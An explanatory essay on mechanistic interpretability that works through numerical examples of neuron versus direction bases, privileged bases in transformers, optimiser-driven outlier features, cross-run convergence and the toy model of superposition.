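# Neurons, directions and the choice of a basis for interpreting neural networks

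## Neurons, directions and what choosing a basis means

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes its result to the next as a list of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use those numbers, and the learned weights that produce them, to explain how the network computes its output. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as a complete account of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

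Anyone interpreting a neural network has to decide early which quantities to examine. In a layer that holds 10,000 numbers, the simplest plan is to ask what each number represents, but later layers work with weighted sums of these numbers, and any weighted sum could be the quantity that matters. Choosing between single numbers and combinations means choosing a *basis*, a set of axes for describing the layer, and a poor choice can make an orderly computation look disordered.

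### What a layer holds

A layer's *activation vector* is the list of numbers it holds for one input. In a language model, each layer has a separate activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A vector of n numbers is also a point in a space with n axes, so we can describe it geometrically.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and then runs that vector through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their outputs to a running sum, the *residual stream*, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it:

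stream after block i = stream after block i − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The neurons sit inside the MLP. In the older, ungated design, which *Distributed Specialization* (2025) analyses, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, adds a constant and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The usual function is GELU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative totals and near the total itself for positive ones. Many newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, use a gated design in which each neuron takes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

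g = w_gate · x  
u = w_up · x  
a = σ(g) × u

Here x is the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, σ is a curve much like GELU, and a is the neuron's activation. The first sum, g, works as a gate on the second, u. Suppose u is 2. If g is 4, then with the curve that Llama uses, σ(g) is about 3.93 and the activation is about 7.86. If g is −4, σ(g) is about −0.07 and the activation shrinks to about −0.14.

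The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream, and the MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. The vector w_down is the neuron's *output vector*. Training fixes it, so only the number a varies from input to input. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, uses this definition to trace *circuits*, small sets of connected units that may carry out a given behaviour.

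We still have to decide whether a gated neuron counts as one feature or two. If u is −2 rather than 2, the activation in the example becomes −7.86, and the neuron's contribution to the residual stream keeps its size but reverses direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two features, one per sign. At large activations, the neuron behaves roughly like the product of g and u and responds to a single input direction for each sign, which is the sum of w_up and w_gate when u is positive and their difference when u is negative.

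Authors also disagree about the word "neuron". *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses it for the entries of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output as neurons, although each entry already mixes the contributions of every hidden unit. It is safer to use the word only for one hidden unit of a layer, taken after its nonlinearity, which in a transformer means one activation a.

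### One vector, two sets of axes

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their activations for some input are 3 and 1, so the activation vector is (3, 1). Suppose also that the network has two *features*, meaning properties of the input or intermediate results that it represents and uses, and that neither lines up with a single neuron. Feature A lies along (1, 1)/√2 and feature B along (1, −1)/√2. Each of these is a *direction*, meaning a vector of length one. Dividing by √2 gives each vector that length.

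To read a feature, one *projects* the activation vector onto the feature's direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. This gives (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.83, for feature A and (3 − 1)/√2, about 1.41, for feature B. These two values are enough to recover the activation vector, because 2.83 times A's direction plus 1.41 times B's direction is (3, 1). So (3, 1) and (2.83, 1.41) describe the same vector in two bases, and the change from one basis to the other is a *rotation* of the axes (strictly, a rotation plus a flip of one axis). The neuron basis has one axis per neuron, so reading neuron 1 is also a projection, onto the direction (1, 0).

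The choice starts to matter when somebody interferes with the layer.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| A projected out | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Zeroing neuron 1 cuts the reading of A by three quarters and flips the sign of the reading of B. If the network's behaviour then changes, the experimenter can't tell which feature was responsible. Projecting out A subtracts the vector's component along A, (2, 2), and leaves (1, −1). The reading of A is then zero, and the reading of B is unchanged.

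Directions look like the better tool here only because the example placed the features along directions. If later layers used the two neurons separately, projecting out A would be the worse intervention, because it lowers both neurons by 2 and leaves neuron 2 at −1. A neuron with the common ReLU nonlinearity can never output −1, since ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The clean result also depends on A and B being at right angles. If B instead lay along the axis of neuron 2, 45 degrees from A, projecting out A would change B's reading from 1 to −1. Such overlaps are unavoidable in *superposition*, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

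Some quantities need more than one number, so representing them takes a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of a few directions. If there is a third neuron, for example, the plane containing A's direction and the third axis is a subspace. If that neuron holds 5, projecting (3, 1, 5) onto the plane gives (2, 2, 5) and removes B's share, (1, −1, 0).

### Why some axes might be special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple reason to think that the axes mean nothing in some parts of a network. Suppose we multiply the vectors that represent words at the start of the network by a random invertible matrix, and multiply the next weights by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the network computes exactly what it did before, even though every entry of every word vector is different. There is therefore no reason to read meaning into the individual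 entries.

This trick fails when a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). In the axes of A and B, the same vector is (1.41, 2.83). Both entries are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and converting back to the original axes gives (3, −1) again. The outcome therefore depends on which axes the function acts along. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a function has a *privileged basis*, and they reserve "neuron" for its axes. In their account, the MLP layers of transformers have a privileged basis, but word vectors and the residual stream do not. However, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the residual stream starts out with no preferred rotation and acquires one during training.

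### What counts as a feature

The definition of a feature given above is loose, and no version satisfies everyone. Elhage and colleagues considered several. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, because a blend of cat and car would then qualify alongside cat and car. Requiring that people understand the property is too narrow, because it excludes properties a network learns before people know about them, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves instead require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a person could name it.

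A separate dispute is whether every feature is a direction. On the linear view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present, as (3, 1) was in the example. Scaling the vector should therefore change the strength of its features but not their meaning. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, tested this by scaling up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction. The image classifier's output changed to cheetah, another big cat. Scaling pushes some later neurons across their thresholds, so length can also affect meaning. Black and colleagues proposed describing networks by the regions of activation space within which no neuron switches on or off, but they did not reject directions.

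### Changing a unit to see what it does

A unit's activity can correlate with a concept even if the network doesn't use that activity. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the unit's activity and observe whether the output changes.

*Ablation* replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Arora and colleagues mainly use the average, because setting the activation to zero may put the layer in a state that ordinary inputs never produce.

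*Steering* adds a vector to the activations, or scales a unit, to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Adding twice A's direction to (3, 1) raises the reading of A by 2 and leaves B unchanged. Scaling an MLP neuron also amounts to adding a vector, since raising the neuron's activation adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream.

An *interchange intervention* copies part of the activation from one input into the run on another, to test whether the output changes as predicted. The copied part doesn't have to be a neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) rotates the activations, swaps chosen coordinates and rotates back. For example, suppose a second input gives (1, 1), where the value of A is 1.41. Copying that value into (3, 1) while keeping B the same produces (2, 0).

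### Where the question came from

The choice between single units and patterns is older than modern networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a local scheme, with one computing element for each entity, with a distributed one, where each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. They favoured the distributed scheme largely because it helps a network generalise. When such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same weight changes raise its estimate that gorillas do, because the two patterns overlap. They granted that a local unit gives the theorist a convenient "handle", but warned that if a network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions, the understanding gained from wiring it by hand is often illusory.

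Their chapter appeared in the two-volume collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In the second volume, Paul Smolensky explained that a network's state can be written in neural coordinates, with one number per unit, or in conceptual coordinates, with one number per meaningful pattern. A linear change of coordinates converts one description into the other. In the two-neuron example, (3, 1) is the neural description and (2.83, 1.41) is the conceptual one. Arora and colleagues cite this chapter for the idea that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* cites it for the same idea.

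*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) discusses a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The result represents coffee, but only as it appears in a cup. Starting from a can or a tree gives a different result. Smolensky saw these results as a family of related vectors, none of which deserved to be called "the" representation of coffee. Anyone who now computes a concept's direction by subtracting one set of activations from another faces the same problem.

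The practice of interpreting single neurons came from neuroscience. Black and colleagues recount that neuroscientists followed the "neuron doctrine" for about a century, trying to understand the brain through the responses of individual neurons. This worked very well in the study of vision. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches, and in 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga's group reported human neurons that seem to represent quite abstract concepts, which gave rise to the phrase "Jennifer Aniston neuron". *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) credits such findings with inspiring the earliest work on artificial networks.

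That work had some successes. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves and little else. But Black and colleagues show another neuron in a version of the same network that responds to dog noses and metal poles (and maybe boats). A neuron that responds strongly to inputs that seem unrelated is *polysemantic*. Language models appeared to contain a great many of them, and researchers turned to directions, and then to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of units to use in place of neurons. Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that the field dismissed the MLP neurons of language models too soon.

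### Three questions about a layer

Are the layer's own axes special, or would a rotated set of axes describe the layer just as well? If they are special, do they match concepts a person would recognise? If they don't, what should replace them?

Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum needed before it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable, but they expect that features will often not align with the axes even when the basis is privileged.

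The answer to the third question depends on why the axes fail, and Bereska and Gavves list several possible reasons. The features may be at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons, as with A and B, and then a rotation is enough. Noise during training, for example from dropout (which randomly switches off units), may have spread one feature over several neurons. Or there may be more features than neurons, and then no rotation can help, because a basis for a layer of n neurons has exactly n axes.

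## Checking whether a layer treats its own axes as special

The cancelling trick from *Toy Models of Superposition* works as a test for any vector inside a network. If one layer writes the vector with weights W₁, the next layer reads it with weights W₂, and R is a rotation, then:

W₂R⁻¹ × RW₁x = W₂W₁x

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) start from this two-layer linear network and ask whether the same freedom remains when a nonlinearity is added.

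A ReLU between the two layers removes that freedom, because rotating the vector before the ReLU can destroy information. The vectors (1, 3) and (2, 2) have no negative entries, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and they stay distinct. In the axes of features A and B from the earlier example, the same vectors are (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 0), and ReLU turns both into (2.83, 0). No choice of W₂ can recover the difference. We can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's activation and halve the weights that multiply it, but neither change mixes one neuron with another.

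Brown and colleagues tested whether retraining could make up for the rotation. They took a small image classifier that scored 92% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity. They froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and then repeated the process for each later layer in turn. Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy. The rotated layers did about as much harm as layers with random, untrained weights. The harm was fairly small in the first few layers and grew with depth.

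### Four places in a transformer

For each vector in a transformer, the question is whether anything acts on its entries one at a time.

| Vector | How the model produces it | What happens to it next | Does the design single out its axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | Linear map, then a nonlinearity on each entry | Linear map | Yes |
| MLP output | Sum of the neurons' output vectors | Addition to the residual stream | No |
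| Attention output | Linear map of averaged vectors | Addition to the residual stream | No |
| Residual stream | Sum of everything written so far | Normalisation, then linear maps | No, once we deal with normalisation |

Gated MLPs treat their own axes as special, just as ungated ones do, because they multiply σ(g) by u entry by entry. Only one matrix separates the MLP's activations from its output, but Arora and colleagues found that circuits built on the two differed in size by a factor of roughly 100.

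The residual stream does have some special directions. At the end of the network, the model compares the stream with one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) treats these vectors as a privileged set of directions in an otherwise arbitrary space. But they need not line up with the stream's axes, and rotating them together with the stream doesn't change the result of the comparison.

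We can still rotate a finished model that uses normalisation, but we have to adjust some weights first. Most current models apply RMSNorm before a block reads the stream. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by its own learned scale. Rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so (3, 1) and its rotated version (2.83, 1.41) are both divided by √5. The learned scales do act on single entries, but a linear map follows them, so we can multiply them into its weights before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). That subtraction is linear too, and we can move it into the weights that write to the stream. During training, however, the learned scales still act on individual entries.

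### Rotation in quantisation

Engineers rotate residual streams to make them easier to quantise. *Quantisation* stores a network's numbers in a few bits each to save memory. Four bits allow 16 levels. If most entries of a vector lie between −1 and 1 but one is 60, evenly spaced levels from −60 to 60 are 8 apart, too coarse to distinguish the ordinary entries. A rotation that spreads the outlier evenly over 100 axes contributes only 6 to each.

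He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, describe two methods that work this way. QuaRot uses random rotations, and SpinQuant uses learned ones. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters with Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). With plain 4-bit rounding, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 14,476. QuaRot reduced it to 16.6, and SpinQuant to 14.9.

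A rotation of the residual stream can be merged into the weights on either side of it, but the nonlinearity separates the MLP activations from the weights before them. The model therefore has to rotate those activations on every run, which is part of the reason both methods slow it down a little.

### Outliers on particular axes

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few axes of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than those on any other axis. If the axes meant nothing, a large feature should instead spread thinly over all of them, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each axis in a stream with d entries. This raises the question of why such large values line up with the axes.

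Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model of 200 million parameters. Its residual stream has 1,280 axes, and in a typical layer between 20 and 60 of them held a value above 6 in size at some point in the test text. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured *kurtosis*. After the mean is subtracted from a vector's entries, kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers divided by the square of the average of their squares. The entries of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A few very large entries raise it sharply. A vector with 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 20 has a kurtosis above 60. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3. However, a kurtosis of 3 would not prove that the axes are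 ordinary.

Elhage and colleagues tested two possible causes of the outliers, LayerNorm and rounding error. When they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has one scale for the whole vector and subtracts no mean, the outliers remained, if anything slightly stronger. Rounding error was plausible because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and separate axes might help with that. But when they rotated the weights of the finished model, its loss barely changed.

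They then trained two models with rotations built in. In one, a single fixed rotation stood between the stream and every layer. In the other, each point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the normal one, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with the single rotation, however, strong outliers reappeared in the rotated vectors that the layers received. With separate rotations, only slight outliers reappeared there. So the outliers follow the axes in which the weights operate, and they become large when all the layers share those axes.

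Elhage and colleagues called Adam the strongest remaining candidate, but did not reach a conclusion. Plain gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its step is the same whichever axes we use. Adam divides each entry of its step by the typical recent size of that entry's gradient. If the gradient stays at (3, 1), SGD steps along (3, 1) and Adam steps along (1, 1). In the axes of A and B, the same gradient is (2.83, 1.41). Adam run in those axes would also step along (1, 1), but that step is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes it is run in.

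### Training with other optimisers

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, followed up by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum (which averages recent gradients). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They considered this conclusive evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis.

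In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. One was their own OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated basis, and rotates the step back. Their basic design used a single scale in RMSNorm. It also modified softmax, the function that divides up attention, so that an attention head could attend to nothing.

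| Optimiser | Change to the basic design | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (also scales each weight's step separately) | None | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | None | 5.0 |
| SGD | None | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | None | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary softmax | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm with one scale per axis | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 |

The top five rows are consistent with Caples and Neuhaus. The bottom three show that the outliers can come back even when Adam no longer works in the network's own axes. A scale per axis is an understandable cause, because it lets training adjust each axis separately. Ordinary softmax is more puzzling, since nothing in it refers to the axes of the stream.

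Other results point to an interaction. He and colleagues tried SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in rotated axes and updates the rotation during training. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, it cut their version of kurtosis, whose minimum is 1, from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping Adam but removing the normalisation layers, while compensating for their loss in other ways, gave 12.0, and combining the two changes gave 1.2. Park and colleagues used Muon, which transforms the whole gradient matrix instead of scaling its entries. With Muon alone, excess kurtosis fell only from 1,819 to 1,575, partly because they still trained the word vectors with Adam. A run without Adam anywhere still reached 361. Excess kurtosis fell to 0.04 only when they also used a single normalisation scale and added a learned matrix next to the word vectors to spread out any outliers.

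The choice of optimiser appears to matter much less during fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports only small differences between Muon and Adam. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about equal on two.

Kaul and colleagues doubt that the outlier axes represent anything, because the same axes stand out whatever the input, and models without outliers predict text about equally well. *TWEO* (2026) likewise treats extreme outliers as mechanical by-products of training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), however, cites experiments in which ablating the outlier axes clearly lowered performance. These findings are compatible, because a trained network can depend on an axis that a different training run would never have needed. The damage from ablation therefore doesn't show that the axis represents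 a concept.

### Do separate runs arrive at the same axes?

If particular axes suit a task, we might expect networks with different random starting weights to end up with similar axes. Brown and colleagues tested this on pairs of image classifiers. Since the order of neurons is arbitrary, they first matched neurons between the two networks to maximize total agreement. The resulting agreement was nearly constant as they widened the networks up to 32-fold. At all but the narrowest width, two trained networks agreed less than two networks with random weights did.

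A layer can need *some* particular set of axes even if training runs don't all find the same one. What the early blocks learn seems to strongly affect which axes the later blocks use. When a second network used frozen copies of the original's first two blocks and learned the rest from scratch, the neurons in its later blocks matched the original's much better.

The neurons of language models show a similar pattern. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning they had a close counterpart in the other models.

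A weaker question is whether a network's own axes match another network's better than rotated axes would. Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues developed a test for this, and Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues applied it to residual streams in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each axis of one model, the test finds the axis of another model whose values correlate with it most strongly over a set of sentences. It then measures each pair's correlation on new sentences, and repeats the procedure with one model's axes rotated.

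De Varda and colleagues compared one small model, Pythia-160M, with 12 others and found a mean correlation of 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs. A second Pythia-160M with a different random start agreed somewhat better overall, at 0.30, but the correlation fell by about as much under rotation. Brain scans of people reading the same sentences showed the same pattern with much lower correlations, which fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. In every comparison, a rotation chosen to give the best match beat the original axes, usually by far more than the original axes beat the random ones.

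Most of this preference comes from training. Between pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, the average advantage of the original axes grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, with the largest rise after about 60 billion tokens. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a stream axis that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons may take on their behaviour, and that Adam may encourage this by scaling the MLP's output weights separately.

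Khosla and colleagues earlier found the same preference in vision and hearing networks and in the sensory areas of the brain, where the original axes come much closer to the best possible match. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' result, because two networks can match poorly overall and still match better than they would after a rotation.

Oskin's results are consistent with the small effect in language models. He used vocabulary directions to align two 12-layer models with different seeds, and found that their directions for concepts in earlier layers were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. He also inserted fixed random rotations partway through such models before training. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality.

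### Looking for clusters around the axes

None of these measurements shows directly whether activation vectors gather around the axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, proposes a way to see it:

1. Take two of the axes that the nonlinearity singles out, and turn a pointer through a full circle in the plane that contains them.
2. At each angle, count the share of activation vectors that lie within a fixed angle of the pointer. Bird's main example uses a cosine of at least 0.9, which means about 26 degrees.
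3. Repeat for every pair of axes, and see whether the share rises each time the pointer passes an axis.

A flat line means that the vectors are as common near these axes as between them. Regular peaks at the axes mean that the vectors cluster there, and peaks halfway between the axes mean that the vectors are more common there than near the axes.

Bird used this to test whether the nonlinearity causes the clustering. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, with activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of the neurons' own axes. One had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. He avoided Adam and normalisation because they might favour axes of their own. After training, the vectors clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neuron axes. This pattern was absent before training. The result is good evidence that the nonlinearity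 can determine where the vectors cluster, at least in small networks. However, the clustering was uneven. In some planes the share varied by around 90% of the data, and in many others it stayed near zero.

### Running the check

For a layer in an actual model, the steps might go as follows:

1. List the operations that write and read the vector. If any acts on entries separately and can't merge into neighbouring weights, the axes are special by design.
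2. If none does, rotate the vector and undo the rotation in the weights. The loss should stay the same, apart from rounding error.
3. Compare the kurtosis of the original vectors with that of randomly rotated ones. A clear difference means that training has singled out some axes even though the design did not.
4. If a second training run is available, match its axes with the first run's, before and after a rotation.

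A positive result makes it reasonable to examine single axes, but doesn't show that features lie along them. Bird similarly notes that clusters could form around an axis without matching any category a person would recognise. Comparisons of neurons with random directions in vision models have given conflicting answers. ReLU also doesn't force features onto the axes. A network could represent feature A along (1, 1)/√2, because ReLU passes (2, 2) through unchanged and the next layer can read A by adding the two neurons' activations.

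## Why features may be spread across many neurons

The best-known explanation for why training would put a feature along (1, 1)/√2, rather than on a single neuron, is a shortage of neurons. If a network uses more features than a layer has neurons, the features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* sets out this argument in full, and this argument became the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence suggests superposition.

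The argument has four premises:

1. The network represents each feature as a direction.
2. It has a use for more features than the layer has neurons.
3. Each feature is active only rarely.
4. When few features are active at once, directions that overlap slightly cause little error.

If all four conditions hold, a network that lets its features overlap will do better than one that gives a few features a neuron each and drops the rest. A layer with n neurons has only n axes, so most of the features must then lie off the axes. Each neuron therefore helps represent many features, which makes it polysemantic.

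### Many features, each of them rare

The first premise is the linear view described earlier, which researchers call the *linear representation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, adding vectors combines features, and scaling a vector changes only how strongly a feature is present.

Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect features to be directions. A neuron takes a weighted sum, so its output rises as the input more closely matches the pattern in its weights. A neuron in the next layer can also pick out a direction in one step, while other codes may need extra layers to decode. The most famous evidence comes from word vectors, where Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

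Nobody has counted the features in a real network, so the claim that they outnumber the neurons is plausible but unproven. Elhage and colleagues give a reference to a particular famous person as an example of a possible feature, and there are a great many famous people. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. But these numbers don't show that features outnumber neurons, because a layer needn't have a separate feature for everything the model knows.

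It is easier to accept that features are rare, since most positions in a photograph don't contain a dog's head and most tokens in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

### Why slight overlap is cheap

An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But if we allow each pair a small overlap, such as a cosine of up to 0.1, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

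Even random directions overlap very little. The entries of a random unit vector in n dimensions are about 1/√n in size. The cosine between two such vectors is the sum of n products, each about 1/n in size and with a random sign. Most of them cancel, so the total is typically about √n × 1/n, or 1/√n, in size. The residual stream of the Llama model above has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions in it is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Among 100,000 random directions there are about five billion pairs, and even the pair that overlaps most has a cosine of only about 0.1.

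Suppose a network stores 100,000 features on random directions in this space, and a later layer reads a feature that is absent. Each active feature adds a small positive or negative amount to the reading, which Elhage and colleagues call *interference*. If k features are active at strength 1, the size of the false reading is typically √k × 0.016.

| Share of the time each feature is active | Features active at once | Typical false reading |
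|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.56 |

An active feature gives a reading of about 1. With ten active features, a later neuron that ignores readings below 0.5 would almost never make a mistake. With 100 active features, about 70 inactive ones would also exceed 0.5 at any moment. Trained directions can do better than random ones, but the argument still depends on each feature being active very rarely.

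### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such an arrangement by itself. They invented data in which they knew the features. Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

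h = Wx  
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that feature i gets in the smaller space. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back by projecting h onto that same direction, and b is a constant for each feature. Training minimises a weighted error, summed over the inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's *importance*. It stands in for the fact that some features help a real network much more than others.

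Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. With two features of importance 1 and a single hidden number, keeping one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of 1. Storing both, with W = [1, −1], makes the first sum 0 and the second 2, for a loss of 2. The linear model therefore keeps only the m most important features.

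The ReLU removes negative interference. With W = [1, −1], one feature pushes h up and the other pushes it down. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the second reading to 0, so the reconstruction is exact. The method fails when both features are active. If their values are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is too low for both.

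So the error from storing both features depends on how often they occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. If the model drops a feature, its best output for that feature is the average, which leaves an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both features leaves an expected error of p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active.

| Chance that a feature is active | Error if the model drops one | Error if it stores both |
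|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two errors are equal when p is 4/7. This threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, storing both is better only when p is below 0.16, because storing the second makes the representation of the first less accurate.

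Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by training ten models at each combination of sparsity and importance. Depending on the combination, the model ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the only dimension and dropped the other feature. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, both in the trained models and in a theoretical calculation, so Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as a phase change.

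With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the model went through several arrangements:

- When the features were always active, the two most important got a dimension each, at right angles, and the model dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two opposite pairs, like the pair in the one-dimensional example. The model dropped the fifth.
- At 90% sparsity, the model stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

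In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and non-neighbouring ones are 144 degrees apart. If one feature is active at 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and adding a negative constant before the ReLU can remove the positive ones. The constant also lowers the active feature's reading, but making all the vectors about 1.2 times as long brings it back to 1. Weaker features are still read too low, and one that is active at 0.5 gives a reading of about 0.28.

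Models with 20 features in five dimensions, or 80 features in 20, behaved much the same way. As sparsity increased, the less important features went into superposition first and the most important last. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, and they were unsure how much would carry over to real networks.

Two aspects of the design call for caution in drawing conclusions about neurons. First, no nonlinearity acts on the entries of h, so its axes are arbitrary. This makes h a better model of the residual stream than of an MLP layer, although Elhage and colleagues also found that a small network can do some computation in superposition, such as taking the absolute values of its inputs. Second, the invented features are independent of one another. "Poodle" is no more similar to "terrier" than to "Tuesday", so a model with too few dimensions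 has no related features to merge into a broader one and can only drop features or let them overlap.

### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even when its layer has enough dimensions for all its features. As with features A and B earlier, rotating the axes may be enough to separate the features.

Neurons can also mix features because the network builds its representations out of reusable parts. Paul Smolensky's *tensor product representations* are a standard way to do this. Suppose a network has to store the order of two words. The vectors for the words are (1, 2) for "cat" and (2, −1) for "dog", and the vectors for the positions are (1, 1) for first place and (1, −1) for second. Multiplying each entry of the vector for "cat" by each entry of the vector for first place gives (1, 1, 2, 2), which represents "cat" in first place. In the same way,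 "dog" in second place is (2, −2, −1, 1). The sum of the two, (3, −1, 1, 3), represents "cat, dog", while "dog, cat" is (3, 1, 1, −3).

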